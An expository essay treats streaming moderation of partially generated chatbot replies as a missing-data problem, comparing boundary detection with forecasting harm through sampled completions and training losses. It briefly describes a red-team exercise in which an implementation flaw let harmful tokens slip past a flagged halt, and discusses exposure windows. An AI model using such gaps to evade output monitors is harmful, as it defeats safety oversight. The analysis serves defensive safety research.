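# Streaming moderation of partial model outputs as a missing-data problem

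## Stopping a reply before it is finished

Streaming moderation means checking a language model's reply for harmful content while the model is still producing it. A classifier takes the user's prompt and the text produced so far and returns a score, and the service cuts the reply off if the score passes a threshold.

The practice exists because language models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one and appends it to the text, until it draws a token that marks the end. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the reply, each new token *y*ₜ is drawn from a distribution *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁). The draw is usually random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies, and the same opening sentence can lead to different continuations.

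A service can send a reply all at once or stream its tokens as the model generates them. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* explains that long outputs take time, and that streaming lets an application print the beginning while the model generates the rest. Most services now stream their replies. *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper on a streaming classifier, points out that a verdict delivered after the last token cannot protect a user who has already read the text.

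The *prefix* is the part of a reply that exists when the classifier decides, and the *remainder* is the part that would follow if nothing stopped generation. The *generator* is the model producing the reply. The *judge* is the person, model or rule that labels a finished reply harmful or safe.

A user might ask about the dangers of a common medicine, and the reply might begin by saying that too much of it can badly injure a person, sometimes before they feel ill. The reply could continue with advice for parents to lock the cabinet and for anyone who has taken too much to call for emergency help at once, or it could continue with instructions for causing the injury. A judge would pass the reply with prevention advice and reject the one with instructions, even though both open with exactly the same words.

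### Where a check can sit

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the timing of checks as a schedule, a list of the points at which the classifier runs. For a reply of *T* tokens, a whole-reply check has the schedule (*T*), meaning the classifier runs once, at the end. A token-level check has the schedule (1, 2, …, *T*), and a sentence-level check runs at each sentence boundary. A hypothetical reply of 400 tokens in 20 sentences would need one run for a whole-reply check, 20 for a sentence-level check and 400 for a token-level check.

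The whole-reply check uses the most text, but a streaming service must either hold the reply back until the check finishes, which makes the user wait, or show tokens before there is a verdict. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the period of unchecked display an exposure window. When a developer requests OpenAI's moderation scores along with a reply, the scores arrive only once the full output is available.

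Checking in chunks reduces the problem, but the provider must still choose whether to hold text until it has been scanned or send it immediately. Amazon Web Services offers both options, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The default mode buffers one or more chunks and scans them before the user gets them. An asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later ones once it finds a problem. Yu and colleagues arrange their buffer so that scanning adds little delay. While the user reads sentences that have already passed, the classifier checks the sentence just completed and the generator produces the next one.

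Chunks can be fixed lengths of text instead of sentences. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes cutting the stream every *N* characters, or using a sliding window that submits the latest *N* characters whenever *X* new ones have accumulated. Because a sliding window drops the oldest text, the text being checked can lack the start of the reply as well as its end.

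With token-level checks, the classifier returns a verdict at every step. *FreoStream* (2026) describes one such system, in which the classifier takes the prompt, the earlier tokens and the new token at step *t*, labels the new token safe or unsafe, and blocks generation if the label is unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on an openly released output classifier, describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as scoring each token and stopping generation when the estimate of harm crosses a threshold. A token-level check uses the whole prefix but often lacks the end of the current sentence, which Yu and colleagues identify as the cause of unstable verdicts. Some systems fall between categories. *PGuard* has a setting that computes a score only once every few tokens, on the grounds that harm usually shows up across phrases and passages.

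### Whole-reply classifiers on fragments

An easy way to build a streaming check is to run a classifier trained on finished replies on each prefix as though it were complete. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, say that this leaves a gap between training and use, which they measured. They trained four models to classify whole replies as harmful or benign, using FineHarm, a data set of 29,000 prompt-reply pairs. Then they tested each model on held-out replies in two ways. In one test, the model received the complete text. In the other, it received every successive prefix, and the reply counted as harmful once a set number of prefixes had scored as harmful. They tuned that number, between one and ten, for the best result.

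For the largest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, macro F1 (a score out of 100 that averages performance on the harmful and benign classes) fell from 92.75 on complete replies to 78.60 on prefixes. The drop came from errors on safe replies. The model correctly passed 93.29 per cent of them when it had the full text but only 63.18 per cent when it worked through prefixes, while the share of harmful replies it caught rose from 92.28 to 98.44 per cent. The share of safe replies passed also fell for the other three models, by 6 to 19 percentage points.

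This differs somewhat from what Li and colleagues predicted. They reasoned that a classifier trained on complete text would judge better as more text arrived, and so would stop harmful replies late. That may also happen, since these percentages don't measure timing. But the larger problem in their results is that the classifier stops replies that should have continued.

The overdose example suggests why. A finished safety leaflet contains both the danger and the advice, and its "safe" label in the training data applies to both together. Its first sentence alone could just as easily open a harmful reply, and nothing in training has taught the classifier how to score text in that situation. More than a third of the benign replies in FineHarm answer prompts with harmful intent, so many of these presumably start with a dangerous subject and could cause the same problem.

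A second cause is the number of checks. A reply checked at every token has hundreds of chances of a wrong verdict, rather than one. Li and colleagues changed both the kind of text and the number of checks, so we can't tell from their comparison how much each contributed. Yu and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity, but they show how large the combined effect can be. The classifier LlamaGuard3 scored an F1 of 91.8 on complete replies in their StreamSafe test set, yet flagged 59 per cent of the safe ones at some point partway through.

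Retraining closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues built a monitor that learns from labels on individual words as well as on whole replies. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 97.45 on streamed text, higher than the ordinary classifier scored on full replies, and needed on average only the first 18 per cent of a reply's tokens. The result is strong, but the test replies came from the same data set as the training replies, and harm in this data tends to be detectable early. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first tenth of their length. In one reply that Li and colleagues quote, the harm comes later. It opens by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then, after the word "However", offers a guide for people determined to do it anyway. The monitor picked up "However" as a cue, but any classifier, regardless of its training, would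 have had little to detect before that word.

### Why a halt cannot be undone

A decision to let the reply continue is provisional, because the classifier will run again at the next token or sentence and the service can still stop then, but a halt is final. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a developer guide for its Claude models, explains that a halt leaves a fragment of text and the stop reason "refusal". The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or clear the conversation, because continuing without a reset brings more refusals. Anthropic also recommends retrying the request on a different Claude model. The user may well get a good answer that way, but it will be a new reply, and the rest of the halted one is never generated.

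Alibaba Cloud tells developers to revoke or replace harmful text already on display, but this doesn't help if the user has already read it. A *late halt* stops a harmful reply only after harmful text has reached the user. A *false halt* stops a reply that the judge would have labelled safe had it finished.

In ordinary operation, the service also can't count its false halts. Counting them requires the judge's label for the finished reply, but a halted reply is never finished, so the service has only the prompt and the prefix. For research or an audit, an operator could let the generator continue privately after each halt and have the judge label the result, though this takes extra computing time.

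### Missing data

Statisticians have worked on gaps of this general kind for decades. In a founding paper, *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made values go missing and still reach correct conclusions. He gave two conditions for likelihood-based and Bayesian methods. The data must be "missing at random", in a technical sense, and the parameter that governs the missingness must be "distinct" from the one under study, meaning roughly that knowing one places no restriction on the other.

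Carpenter and Smuk, in *Missing data* (2021), explain the technical sense with a variable *X* that has gaps and variables *Y* and *Z* that are complete. Statisticians distinguish three missingness mechanisms, abbreviated MCAR, MAR and MNAR, by what the probability of a gap in *X* depends on. Stef van Buuren's textbook illustrates all three with a weighing scale in the section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

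- *Missing completely at random*: the probability of a gap depends on none of the variables. The scale's batteries run out, and the weights that go unrecorded are no heavier or lighter than the rest.
- *Missing at random*: the probability depends on *Y* or *Z* but, once those are known, not on *X*. The scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone has noted the surface for every weighing, and failures on each kind of surface strike heavy and light objects alike, then the notes account for the gaps.
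- *Missing not at random*: the probability depends on *X* itself even after taking *Y* and *Z* into account. The scale fails more often with heavier objects, so the missing weights are disproportionately the heavy ones.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a very regular pattern as long as the observed data explain it.

When they do, the analyst can use *imputation*, filling each gap with a plausible value. Carpenter and Smuk show that this works because, if *X* is missing at random, its distribution given *Y* and *Z* is the same whether or not it was observed. The analyst can therefore learn from the complete records how *X* varies with *Y* and *Z*, then draw values for the gaps. A single filled-in value would look more certain than it is, so *multiple imputation* fills the gaps several times by random draws, analyses each version and combines the results.

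The observed data cannot show whether values are missing at random or missing not at random, because telling the two apart would require the missing values. Carpenter and Smuk advise repeating the analysis under different assumptions about the missing values to see how much the conclusions change.

### The halted reply and the patient who leaves a trial

When a reply is streamed, the prompt and the prefix are observed and the rest of the reply is missing. The quantity of interest is the label that the judge would give the finished reply. Kavumba and colleagues come close to this framing when they contrast moderating prompts, which are fully observed, with moderating streamed replies, which are not. But they treat the task as forecasting, and the analogy to Rubin's framework goes beyond what they propose.

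The closest familiar case is probably a patient who drops out of a clinical trial. *Missing Data*, a site run by statisticians at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gives this example in its opening lines. Suppose a patient has her blood pressure taken monthly and stops coming after the third visit. Her three readings correspond to the prefix, and the ones she would have given later correspond to the remainder. If she left because she moved away, the gap probably carries no information about her health. If she left because she had begun to feel worse, and the three readings don't show it, her missing readings differ from those of patients who had the same first three readings and stayed.

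The classifier stops a reply because of its score for the prompt and prefix, both of which the service has on file. This is more like a doctor withdrawing a patient from a trial because of her chart than a patient leaving for private reasons. Missing at random is therefore a more natural starting point for halted replies than for patients who leave for private reasons, provided nothing else influenced the decision to stop.

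The comparison with clinical trials is also weak in other respects. In a trial, some patients with similar readings usually stay to the end, and their later readings can help fill the gap. A classifier with a fixed threshold will halt every reply with the same prompt and prefix, so there may be no finished reply to borrow from. Trial statisticians also have to decide which conditions the filled-in readings should represent. According to the London site, patients who stop taking the trial drug often leave the trial early, so their missing readings all fall in a period off the drug. It suggests filling them in from data collected off the drug. For a halted reply, the remainder of interest is what the model would have written without the halt, so it should be filled in from uninterrupted generation.

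A service can easily get such text by having a language model continue the overdose opening, as many times as the service is willing to pay for, whereas a trial cannot return the patient to her third visit and observe the following months again. Some continuations would recommend locking medicine cabinets and calling emergency numbers, and others might give instructions for an overdose. The share that the judge labels harmful estimates the *harm probability*, which is the chance, given the prompt and the prefix, that the finished reply would be judged harmful.

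## What the decision to halt is a judgement about

A streaming classifier's score for a prefix can mean several things. In *boundary detection*, it indicates whether the prefix is already harmful, whatever follows. In *forecasting*, it estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. An operator might also want to know the *preventable harm*, which is the further harm that stopping now would avoid.

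Kavumba and colleagues use the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must" to distinguish boundary detection from forecasting. The fragment contains no instructions, so a boundary detector may pass it, but a forecaster should give it a high score if its likely continuations are harmful. Their forecast covers the whole finished reply, including any harm already in the prefix, so it doesn't measure how much harm a halt would prevent.

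### Three moments in the overdose reply

In the overdose example, the three answers can all differ. Suppose the reply has just said that too much of the medicine can injure a person. One in ten continuations gives instructions for causing the injury, always with ten harmful details, and the other nine give only prevention advice. The table uses made-up numbers to trace a reply that takes the harmful course.

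| Moment | Is the prefix already harmful? | Harm probability | Harmful details a halt would prevent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the opening sentence | No | 10% | 1 |
| After a sentence announcing the instructions | No | 95% | 9.5 |
| After the tenth detail, before a closing remark | Yes | 100% | 0 |

A boundary detector would flag only the last of these moments, when all ten details are already on the screen. If it ran at every token, it would halt at the first detail and prevent the other nine. A forecaster would score the last two moments almost equally, although a halt prevents nearly everything at the earlier one and nothing at the last.

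To estimate preventable harm, a service needs a measure of how much harm a text does, which a yes-or-no label doesn't provide. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such a measure in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They paid outsiders to try to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past Anthropic's classifiers, and graded the answers against checklists of technical details. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least half as high as the average answer from a model with no safety training. The researchers graded only finished answers, but a service could use the checklists to score a prefix and its possible continuations, then take the difference between the scores.

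The same trial showed that preventable harm depends partly on the system around the classifier. One attack looked like a complete success until the researchers found an implementation error. The classifier had correctly flagged the output, but the error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens before the halt took effect.

### The argument for averaging over the remainder

The missing-data view favours forecasting over boundary detection. Parts of the argument appear in several papers, though nobody seems to have set it out in this form. It has three premises:

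1. The label "harmful" or "safe" belongs to the finished reply.
2. The remainder is unseen, but it has a probability distribution given the prompt and the prefix.
3. A decision that depends on something unseen should average over the values it might take.

The conclusion is that a halt should rest on the harm probability. Write *r* for a possible remainder, and let *L* be 1 if the judge would label the finished reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability after *t* tokens is then

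*h*ₜ = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) · *L*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, *r*)

After the opening sentence of the overdose reply, this is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 10 per cent.

The premise about labels fits most safety data sets, which carry one label per reply. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, this is because harmfulness often depends on how words combine and on their context, so a single token rarely has a stable label. That argument applies to single tokens, but a prefix is a longer text that a judge can read. For the report's test set, a language model assessed the first sentence of each reply, then the first two, and so on, until it classified a prefix as unsafe.

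A prefix can therefore have its own label, and its relation to the final label depends on whether later text can undo harm. Weapon-making instructions remain dangerous whatever follows them. Under a policy that forbids such content outright, a finished reply is harmful exactly when one of its prefixes is, and the harm probability jumps to 1 as soon as a prefix becomes harmful. Boundary detection and forecasting can then disagree only about prefixes that are still harmless. Li and colleagues assume a version of this rule, that harmful tokens occur only in harmful replies.

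Other kinds of harm depend on the whole text. A reply might state a hateful conspiracy theory in order to refute it, and a judge who rejected the opening could reasonably pass the full reply. In other replies, which are harmful, nobody can find the point where the harm starts. If the labelling model can't find a starting point, *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a paper on safety checks for locally run models, counts all the intermediate positions used in training as safe and keeps the unsafe label only on the final token. The premise that the label belongs to the finished reply is strongest for cases like these and weakest for forbidden instructions.

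The premise about the distribution is unusually well supported, because the process that would have produced the missing text of a halted reply is available. The probability of a given remainder is the product of the generator's next-token probabilities along it. In ordinary multiple imputation, which *Multiple Imputation* (2018) reviews, someone has to choose the model that fills in the missing values, and that model may be wrong.

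This matters because language models are not always a good source of imputations. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that repeated draws from a language model are not proper multiple imputation, because their spread may not reflect the full uncertainty about the missing values. The missing values there are people's survey answers, which a language model can only imitate. In streaming moderation, the missing values are the rest of the generator's own output, so its draws have the right spread as long as the operator keeps the same settings. If the operator samples from a different model, the warning applies.

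Some services remove the randomness by always choosing the most likely token. The reply can then continue in only one way, so the probability that it will be harmful is either 0 or 1. A classifier that has only the partial reply can't determine which, so its forecast reflects its own uncertainty rather than any randomness in the generator.

If the service wants the harm probability, averaging needs no further assumption, because the formula above is the law of total probability. Statisticians do something similar when they predict a yes-or-no outcome from incomplete records. *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome* (2018) builds such prediction rules from past cases whose outcomes are known, so those outcomes can help fill the gaps, whereas a streaming classifier has to decide before there is any outcome.

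Some evidence suggests that considering the rest of a reply improves decisions to halt it. The paper on *FreoStream* gives the example of a classifier that halts at the word "overdose" in a passage about preventing one. In the system it describes, when the ordinary classifier flags a reply, a second check predicts a summary of the continuation, reasons about the whole reply and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are unsafe. On four collections of sensitive but harmless material, it blocked 7.2 per cent of cases on average, against 28.7 per cent without the second check. Attacks succeeded about equally often, at 12.5 and 12.0 per cent. The second check adds reasoning as well as prediction, so the improvement may not all come from looking ahead. It also relies on one predicted continuation rather than averaging over many.

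The weak point of the averaging premise is the choice of what to average. The harm probability averages a label, which counts a mildly offensive reply and a usable weapon recipe the same. It also ignores how much of the harm has already reached the user. If *H* measures the amount of harm in a text, the preventable harm is

*g*ₜ = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) · [*H*(finished reply) − *H*(prefix)]

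The expected harm still to come, like the probability that the full reply is harmful, is an average over the ways the reply could continue, but it is closer to what a service needs when deciding whether to stop. The two are proportional when harmful replies are all about equally bad and none of the harm has happened yet. So the argument supports looking ahead, but it supports forecasting the final label only when that label is a good proxy for the remaining harm.

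### Objections about text that never existed

A sceptic could say that nothing is missing when a reply is halted. A patient who leaves a trial still has a blood pressure that a nurse could have measured, but the tokens after a halt don't exist, so an imputation has no true value to approximate.

But trial statisticians also deal with values that never existed. Suppose a patient stops taking the drug and researchers want to know what her blood pressure would have been if she had continued. Nobody could have measured it, but the researchers can still impute it, because imputation requires a probability distribution for the absent values and doesn't require that the values exist. The *Multiple Imputation* review also notes that the method has proved useful for problems other than ordinary gaps in records.

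A halted reply is in one respect easier to recover than the patient's reading. Software draws tokens using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An operator who has recorded the seed and the settings can, in principle, rerun the generator and get the text that the halt cut off.

The sceptic is right that, without the seed, there may be no fact about whether this reply would have turned out harmful. Nobody could then confirm a forecast of 10 per cent for a single reply, so an auditor can test such forecasts only across many replies with similar prefixes.

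Another objection is that the user may have read nothing harmful when the reply stops. If the reply has said only that a medicine can be dangerous, it may seem wrong to judge that harmless sentence by instructions that were never written.

This objection describes the situation after a halt, but the service has to decide before it, when the instructions may still arrive. The user may be safe afterwards because of the halt. The objection is correct, though, for an auditor who wants to know what the user was exposed to, and boundary detection is the right tool for that purpose.

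The objection is also stronger when the service can delay showing text to the user. If it holds each sentence until the classifier has checked it, as Yu and colleagues do, a boundary detector can catch the first harmful sentence before the user sees it, so the service has less reason to act on a forecast. Forecasting is more useful when tokens appear as soon as they are generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* acknowledges that its classifier always lets through the tokens between the start of the harm and the halt, and recommends a short buffer for services that can't tolerate any leakage on the most severe topics.

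### What the training losses reward

Developers train a classifier by choosing a *loss*, a number that is larger when the scores are worse, and adjusting the classifier to reduce it. The labels and the loss together determine what the score means. The systems here mostly use cross-entropy, which for a score *s* between 0 and 1 is −log *s* at a position labelled harmful and −log(1 − *s*) at a position labelled safe.

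For boundary detection, developers can label each position by whether harm has begun. *HaloGuard 2.0* defines the *onset* as the first character of the earliest span that makes a reply unsafe. Tokens before the onset count as safe and later ones as unsafe, even if the reply began with a refusal. In replies that turn harmful partway, errors within 16 tokens of the onset count three or five times as much, depending on the training phase, so that the classifier learns when to flag. *Run One, Get Two* applies the same labels at a random sample of positions. Yu and colleagues cut unsafe replies just before the first unsafe sentence and use what remains as safe examples. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, also uses boundary labels, which its developers find by sampling continuations.

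Li and colleagues mix the two questions. Their loss combines word labels, a label for the whole reply and a term that links them, −log(1 − *a* + *ab*), where *a* is the score for the whole reply and *b* is the highest token score. This term becomes very large if the whole reply scores as harmful but no token does. They describe the token score as an estimate for the entire reply, including text still to come, but the word labels mark only the nouns, verbs and similar words in harmful sentences. The score is therefore partly a forecast and partly a record of what has already appeared.

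Sharma and colleagues set out to forecast. They gave every prefix the label of the finished text. For a text of *T* tokens with final label *y*, their loss is

λ · *L*(next token) + Σₜ *L*(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*

Here *p*ₜ is the classifier's prediction after *t* tokens, and the second *L* is cross-entropy. The first term trains the model to predict the next token. It serves as regularisation, a way of limiting overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

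Kavumba and colleagues object that copying the final label backwards marks generic openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe reply. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, make the same complaint. It is a fair description of the label on any one reply, but a classifier trains on many replies with the same opening. If a fraction *q* of them are harmful, the average loss at that opening is

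−*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*)

This is lowest when *s* = *q*, so the score that minimises the loss is the share of such replies that turned out harmful. Each copied label comes from a single continuation, so it is a very noisy estimate of the harm probability, but the errors average out over enough replies. Kavumba and colleagues' own method reduces the noise by sampling several continuations of each prefix.

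#### A harmless opening that two replies share

An example in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) makes the differences between the losses easy to calculate. Two training texts share a harmless prefix, but one continues with harmful content and the other stays harmless. With ordinary cross-entropy and copied labels, *q* is one half, so training pushes the score throughout the prefix towards 0.5.

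Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the prefix is harmless. They are right if the task is boundary detection, since the prefix contains nothing harmful whatever follows it, and its score should be close to 0. For forecasting, 0.5 is correct because half the texts with this opening turned out to be harmful.

Even as a forecast, 0.5 is correct only for the training data. Developers often include far more harmful text in it than a service would normally produce. If only one reply in a hundred with this opening turns harmful in use, the forecast should be 0.01. A service that used 0.5 as the probability of harm would overestimate it by a factor of 50.

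Sharma and colleagues also moved away from the plain forecast during training. They gradually replaced the score at each position with the *cumulative maximum*, the highest score so far:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

The weight ω on the maximum score starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Training moves toward the maximum because a service can't take back a halt, so one high score blocks everything after it. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring position then receives a training signal.

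In the two-text example, the maximum lowers the best score for the shared prefix. Suppose that the prefix has 20 tokens, all with score *s*, and that the safe text has 80 more. Once ω is 1, a high *s* counts against the safe text at all 100 positions, because a running maximum can never fall. It helps with the harmful text at only 20 positions, since higher scores take over when the harm appears. The part of the loss that depends on *s* is therefore

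−20 log *s* − 100 log(1 − *s*)

This is lowest at *s* = 20/120, or about 0.17. That number is a forecast, lowered by the loss to discourage acting on it too early, rather than a boundary verdict or a harm probability. The reduction grows with the length of the safe text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports another drawback of relying on a maximum: a few striking words can dominate the score and cause false alarms in harmless conversations.

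Cunningham and colleagues changed the weighting of positions instead. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, and averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens at a time to smooth out isolated spikes. A raw score *z* of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and higher values mean more harmful. They then weighted the loss at each position by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/τ)

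where the sum runs over all the positions in the text and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. Positions that the probe already considers harmful get most of the weight.

A simplified version of the example has two positions in each text, one in the shared prefix and one after it. The prefix has a raw score of 0, and the later position scores 4 in the harmful text and −4 in the safe one. The prefix then has a weight of 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018, in the harmful text and 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982, in the safe text. If the weights are held fixed for one step of training, the "safe" label affects the prefix score about 55 times as strongly as the "harmful" label, and the score falls well below 0.5.

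In this way, the probe can learn something close to boundary detection without anyone marking where harm begins. Wei and colleagues point to a broader family of methods, *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of items and the learner has to infer which items account for them. However, the weighted loss lowers a harmless prefix's score only if some training texts continue it safely. If every training text with a certain opening turns harmful, the probe may flag that opening before any harm appears.

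#### Whether a score may fall

Wei and colleagues start with copied final labels and refine them after each pass through the training data. They find where the classifier's score rose within each harmful reply and shift the targets to rise at the same places. They also penalise any fall in the score from one token to the next. This penalty suits boundary detection when later text can't undo harm, because once a prefix is harmful, every longer prefix is too.

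A forecast has to be free to fall. If *v* is a possible next token, the harm probability satisfies

*h*ₜ = Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) · *h*ₜ₊₁(*v*)

where *h*ₜ₊₁(*v*) is the harm probability after adding *v*. The current forecast is the average of the possible next ones, so if some tokens would raise it, others must lower it. When the overdose reply moves on to locking medicine cabinets, its harm probability should drop from 10 per cent towards zero. A penalty on falling scores discourages exactly this correction.

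### How the tests favour one answer

In published comparisons, the weighted loss does better than ordinary cross-entropy. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe trained with the weighted loss and smoothing missed fewer attacks than probes trained with ordinary cross-entropy or either version of the cumulative maximum. The *SingProbe Technical Report* compares losses using the same training data, base model and classifier design. It measures token-level AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful position scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Averaged over three test sets, the AUC was 0.923 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.948 with Cunningham and colleagues' loss.

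Neither comparison measures how well the scores forecast harm. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, every position before the onset counts as safe, so a forecaster that correctly raised its score just before the harm began would be penalised. One group of test replies consists of safe openings from existing replies with new, safe continuations, and the classifier is supposed to flag none of them at any point. A good forecaster might reasonably give some of those openings intermediate scores.

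Training data can also make the questions hard to tell apart. In the first collection of replies behind *HaloGuard 2.0*, 97.8 per cent of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token, so their onset labels and copied final labels are identical. A classifier could also score well by judging only the prompt, and the developers found that theirs largely did this. They tested it on 332 prompts, each paired with one safe reply and one that turned harmful partway through. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9 per cent of pairs, both replies in 45.8 per cent and neither in 40.4 per cent.

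On the harmful replies, the classifier's first flag typically came 40 tokens before the onset. But it never flagged a safe reply without also flagging its harmful partner, which suggests that it was reacting to the prompt they shared rather than forecasting the harm.

The developers then added pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, with about half of the unsafe ones starting safely. They trained a copy of the classifier on these pairs and averaged its parameters with the original's. In one round, the retrained copy before averaging had a recall of 72.6 per cent for mid-reply onsets, against 47.6 per cent for the averaged version. On standard tests of whether a reply was harmful at all, the retrained copy had a lower F1, at 76.3 against 81.0.

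## Filling in the remainder by sampling completions

The harm probability is an average over every way a reply could continue, and there are far too many to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a remainder of just two tokens already has ten billion possible forms. A service can estimate the average by sampling instead:

1. Give a language model the prompt and the prefix, and let it write until it draws the token that marks the end.
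2. Do this *M* times, independently, to get *M* remainders.
3. Join each remainder to the prefix and have the judge label the finished reply, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe.
4. Average the *M* labels.

The model that writes the remainders is the *continuation model*, which may or may not be the generator. A prefix joined to one of these remainders is a *sampled completion*, which many papers call a rollout. If *r*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the *m*-th remainder, the estimate is

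*ĥ*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σₘ *L*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, *r*⁽ᵐ⁾)

In the overdose example, two of 16 sampled completions of the opening sentence might contain instructions. The estimate would then be 12.5 per cent, compared with a true value of 10 per cent.

Sampling completions live takes a lot of computation. If a 400-token reply has 20 equal sentences and the service samples 16 completions after each of the first 19, each bringing the reply to 400 tokens, the judge must read 304 completions. Generating them takes 60,800 tokens, 152 times as many as the reply contains. Published systems avoid most of this computation, either by sampling in advance and training a classifier to predict the average, or by looking ahead only when a faster classifier has already flagged the reply.

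### Imputation for prediction

Sampling the rest of a sequence is a form of imputation, and it has a precedent outside moderation. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) consider a news service that has just published an article and wants to know how engaging readers will find it. They treat the reactions of future readers as missing data, whereas the usual Bayesian approach estimates a hidden quality of the article. A sequence model takes the headline and the reactions so far and generates the remaining reactions one at a time. The service then computes the article's average engagement from the completed record, and repeating the process gives a range of averages. Cai and colleagues prove that if the sequence model has the correct distribution, each of these averages is a draw from the distribution of the true average, given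 what the service has observed.

This becomes the procedure above if a prompt replaces the headline, tokens replace the reactions and the judge's label replaces average engagement. Cai and colleagues also note that when the model does contain a hidden quality, their sampling matches the sampling used in multiple imputation. They don't discuss moderation, so applying their work to it is an analogy, but their result doesn't depend on what the sequence is made of.

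Sampling only the next sentence isn't enough to estimate whether the finished reply will be rejected. Suppose that two openings each have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a dangerous detail in the next sentence, and that the judge rejects only replies with ten such details. If each of the next ten sentences has an independent 50 per cent chance of containing one, the chance of all ten is 1 in 1,024. If the first detail guarantees the other nine, the chance is 1 in 2. Only completions that run to the end reveal this difference.

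#### Why one best guess is not enough

Analysts mostly use multiple imputation to estimate a property of a population, such as an average or the effect of a drug. In *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) examine which methods also work for predicting the label of a single case. They start with a predictor that is optimal for complete records and apply it to a record with gaps. If the values are missing at random, the best possible prediction comes from drawing the missing values from their distribution given the observed ones, running the predictor on each completed record and averaging the results. In streaming moderation, the judge corresponds to the complete-record predictor.

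Filling in one typical value doesn't work in general, as one of their examples shows. Let *X* be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the outcome be *X*² plus some noise. If *X* is missing, the obvious value to fill in is its mean, 1/2, which gives a prediction of 1/4. But the average of *X*² is 1/3, because the outcome isn't a linear function of *X*.

A judge's label is highly nonlinear, since it jumps from 0 to 1. The most likely continuation of the overdose opening is prevention advice. A service that filled in only that continuation would get a label of 0 and ignore the 10 per cent chance that the model gives instructions.

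Josse and colleagues also prove that a cruder method, replacing every gap with the same constant, can still give the best prediction. The constant must be used in the training data as well as in use, and the learner must be flexible enough and have enough data to learn what the constant implies. The method fails when the predictor was trained only on complete records, without any filled-in values.

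The proof covers numerical records rather than text, but it closely parallels streaming, where the blank after a prefix works like the constant. Training on whole replies doesn't teach a classifier to interpret that blank, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues measured when they ran such classifiers on prefixes. A classifier trained on prefixes can learn what usually follows them, without sampling anything when it runs. But it needs a label for each training prefix, and sampling completions is one way to produce those labels.

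#### Deciding before the data are complete

*Classifying With Confidence From Incomplete Information* (Parrish, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) studies a problem even closer to halting. A classifier receives a signal over time, such as a heart recording, and should assign a label as soon as it safely can. The paper defines *reliability* as the probability that a label assigned now matches the one the classifier would assign to the complete signal. Ideally, the classifier assigns a label once its reliability reaches a chosen threshold, and waits for more data until then. If the classifier is the judge and the label is "harmful", reliability is the harm probability.

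They expected this probability to be too hard to compute directly in most cases. Their practical rule is deliberately cautious. It finds a region that contains enough of the probability for the complete signal and assigns a label only if the classifier would give the same label everywhere in that region. In tests on three collections of time series, the early labels matched the final ones more often than the threshold required. Text has no similarly convenient regions, but a language model can generate completions, so a service can estimate the ideal rule by counting how many receive each label.

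A streaming service should use the rule only to decide when to halt a reply. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the rule would also label the overdose reply safe after the first sentence and end the checks. Stopping early makes sense when each new measurement costs money or delays a decision. A streaming service loses little by continuing to check, and if it stopped, it would miss the one reply in ten that turns harmful.

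Parrish and colleagues list the standard options when part of a case is missing at prediction time, which Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, had compared for classification trees:

- *Point imputation* fills in one value.
- *Distribution imputation* considers the range of possible values and how likely each is.
- *Reduced models* fill in nothing. The analyst trains a classifier to work with only the values that are present.

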